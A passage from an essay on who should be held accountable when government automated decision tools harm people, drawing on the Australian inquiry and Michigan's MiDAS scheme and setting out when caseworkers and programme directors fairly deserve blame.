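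The Australian inquiry found that very senior leaders repeatedly blamed their peers, their own leaders and, "most disappointingly, their junior staff", according to the Australian Public Service Commission. Many also said they had been too busy to give the risks enough attention. The inquiry responded that leaders may delegate functions but remain accountable for the work.

### Would anyone ask questions without personal consequences?

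Protecting officials from blame also has a drawback. An official who delays a popular project to test it will annoy her superiors straight away. If she lets it go ahead and it harms people, the damage may take years to come to light, and she may have retired by then, so the safest course for her career is to ask no questions.

Both scandals fit this argument. Moffett-Massey kept the decision rules after her own adviser warned against them, and she never had to pay damages. In Australia, the anti-corruption commission blamed a rushed timetable and a superior's unreasonable pressure for part of what Withnell did. A realistic prospect of demotion for carelessness would have given officials a reason to resist that pressure. But this is an inference from how people behaved when the risk was low. Neither country tried a stricter regime and compared the results.

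Fear of consequences can also make officials hide what they know, so a government will often have to choose between punishing them and learning from them. By 2017, admitting the truth to the Ombudsman would probably have exposed Wilson's own failure to check that the scheme was lawful. Heavier penalties might have made her more careful in 2015, but they would also have given her more reason to conceal the problem afterwards. The anti-corruption commission got its most useful admissions from witnesses who had to answer and whose answers prosecutors could not use.

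Personal damages are the least suitable consequence for an honest mistake. A model that cuts care for thousands of people can cause losses far larger than any director could pay, and few sensible people would take the job if they were liable for them. It makes more sense for the state to compensate the claimants and for the agency to discipline an official who was careless. Personal suits are easier to justify against someone who lied about a tool or knowingly used it unlawfully. Discipline would work better if it also applied to former staff, because officials could otherwise avoid it by leaving.

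### When blame is fair

An official deserves blame for a tool's error only if she had the authority and enough time to prevent it, and either had the information she needed or had a fair chance of getting it.

For the home-care caseworker, authority means that she can change 30 hours to 50 without asking permission and without being penalised for departing from the model. She also needs enough time, which can be measured. A caseworker with 40 reassessments to complete in a month of 150 working hours has 3 hours and 45 minutes for each. If the visit, the travel and the questionnaire take three and a half hours, she has 15 minutes left to question the figure and write her reasons, which is too little if the department wants two pages for every change. Finally, she needs to know which clients the model handles badly and roughly how much night-time help its estimate already includes.

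If she had all of this and approved the cut without looking at it, a reprimand would be fair. If the department gave her only the 15 minutes, the person who set her workload should answer for the cut instead.

The programme director needs the power to refuse or suspend the model even when the department head wants the savings. She also needs time for a trial before launch, and access to the test results, legal advice and complaints. But she has a stronger duty than the caseworker to seek out information about the model, because she decides that thousands of people will depend on it. She can fairly plead ignorance if the vendor deceived her, but not if she never asked for an error rate. If she asked for a trial and the department head refused to pay for it, the head should take most of the blame, provided the director objected in writing and did not then sign a statement that the model was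 safe.

By this standard, the evidence against Moffett-Massey was strong, though no jury ever heard it. She had final authority over MiDAS, she ran the agency for 16 months before it switched off the automated findings, and her adviser had told her what was wrong. The evidence against Geskey is more mixed. He gave the right advice and said he had no power to change the forms on his own, but he also drafted the letter defending the automated findings when federal officials objected to them.
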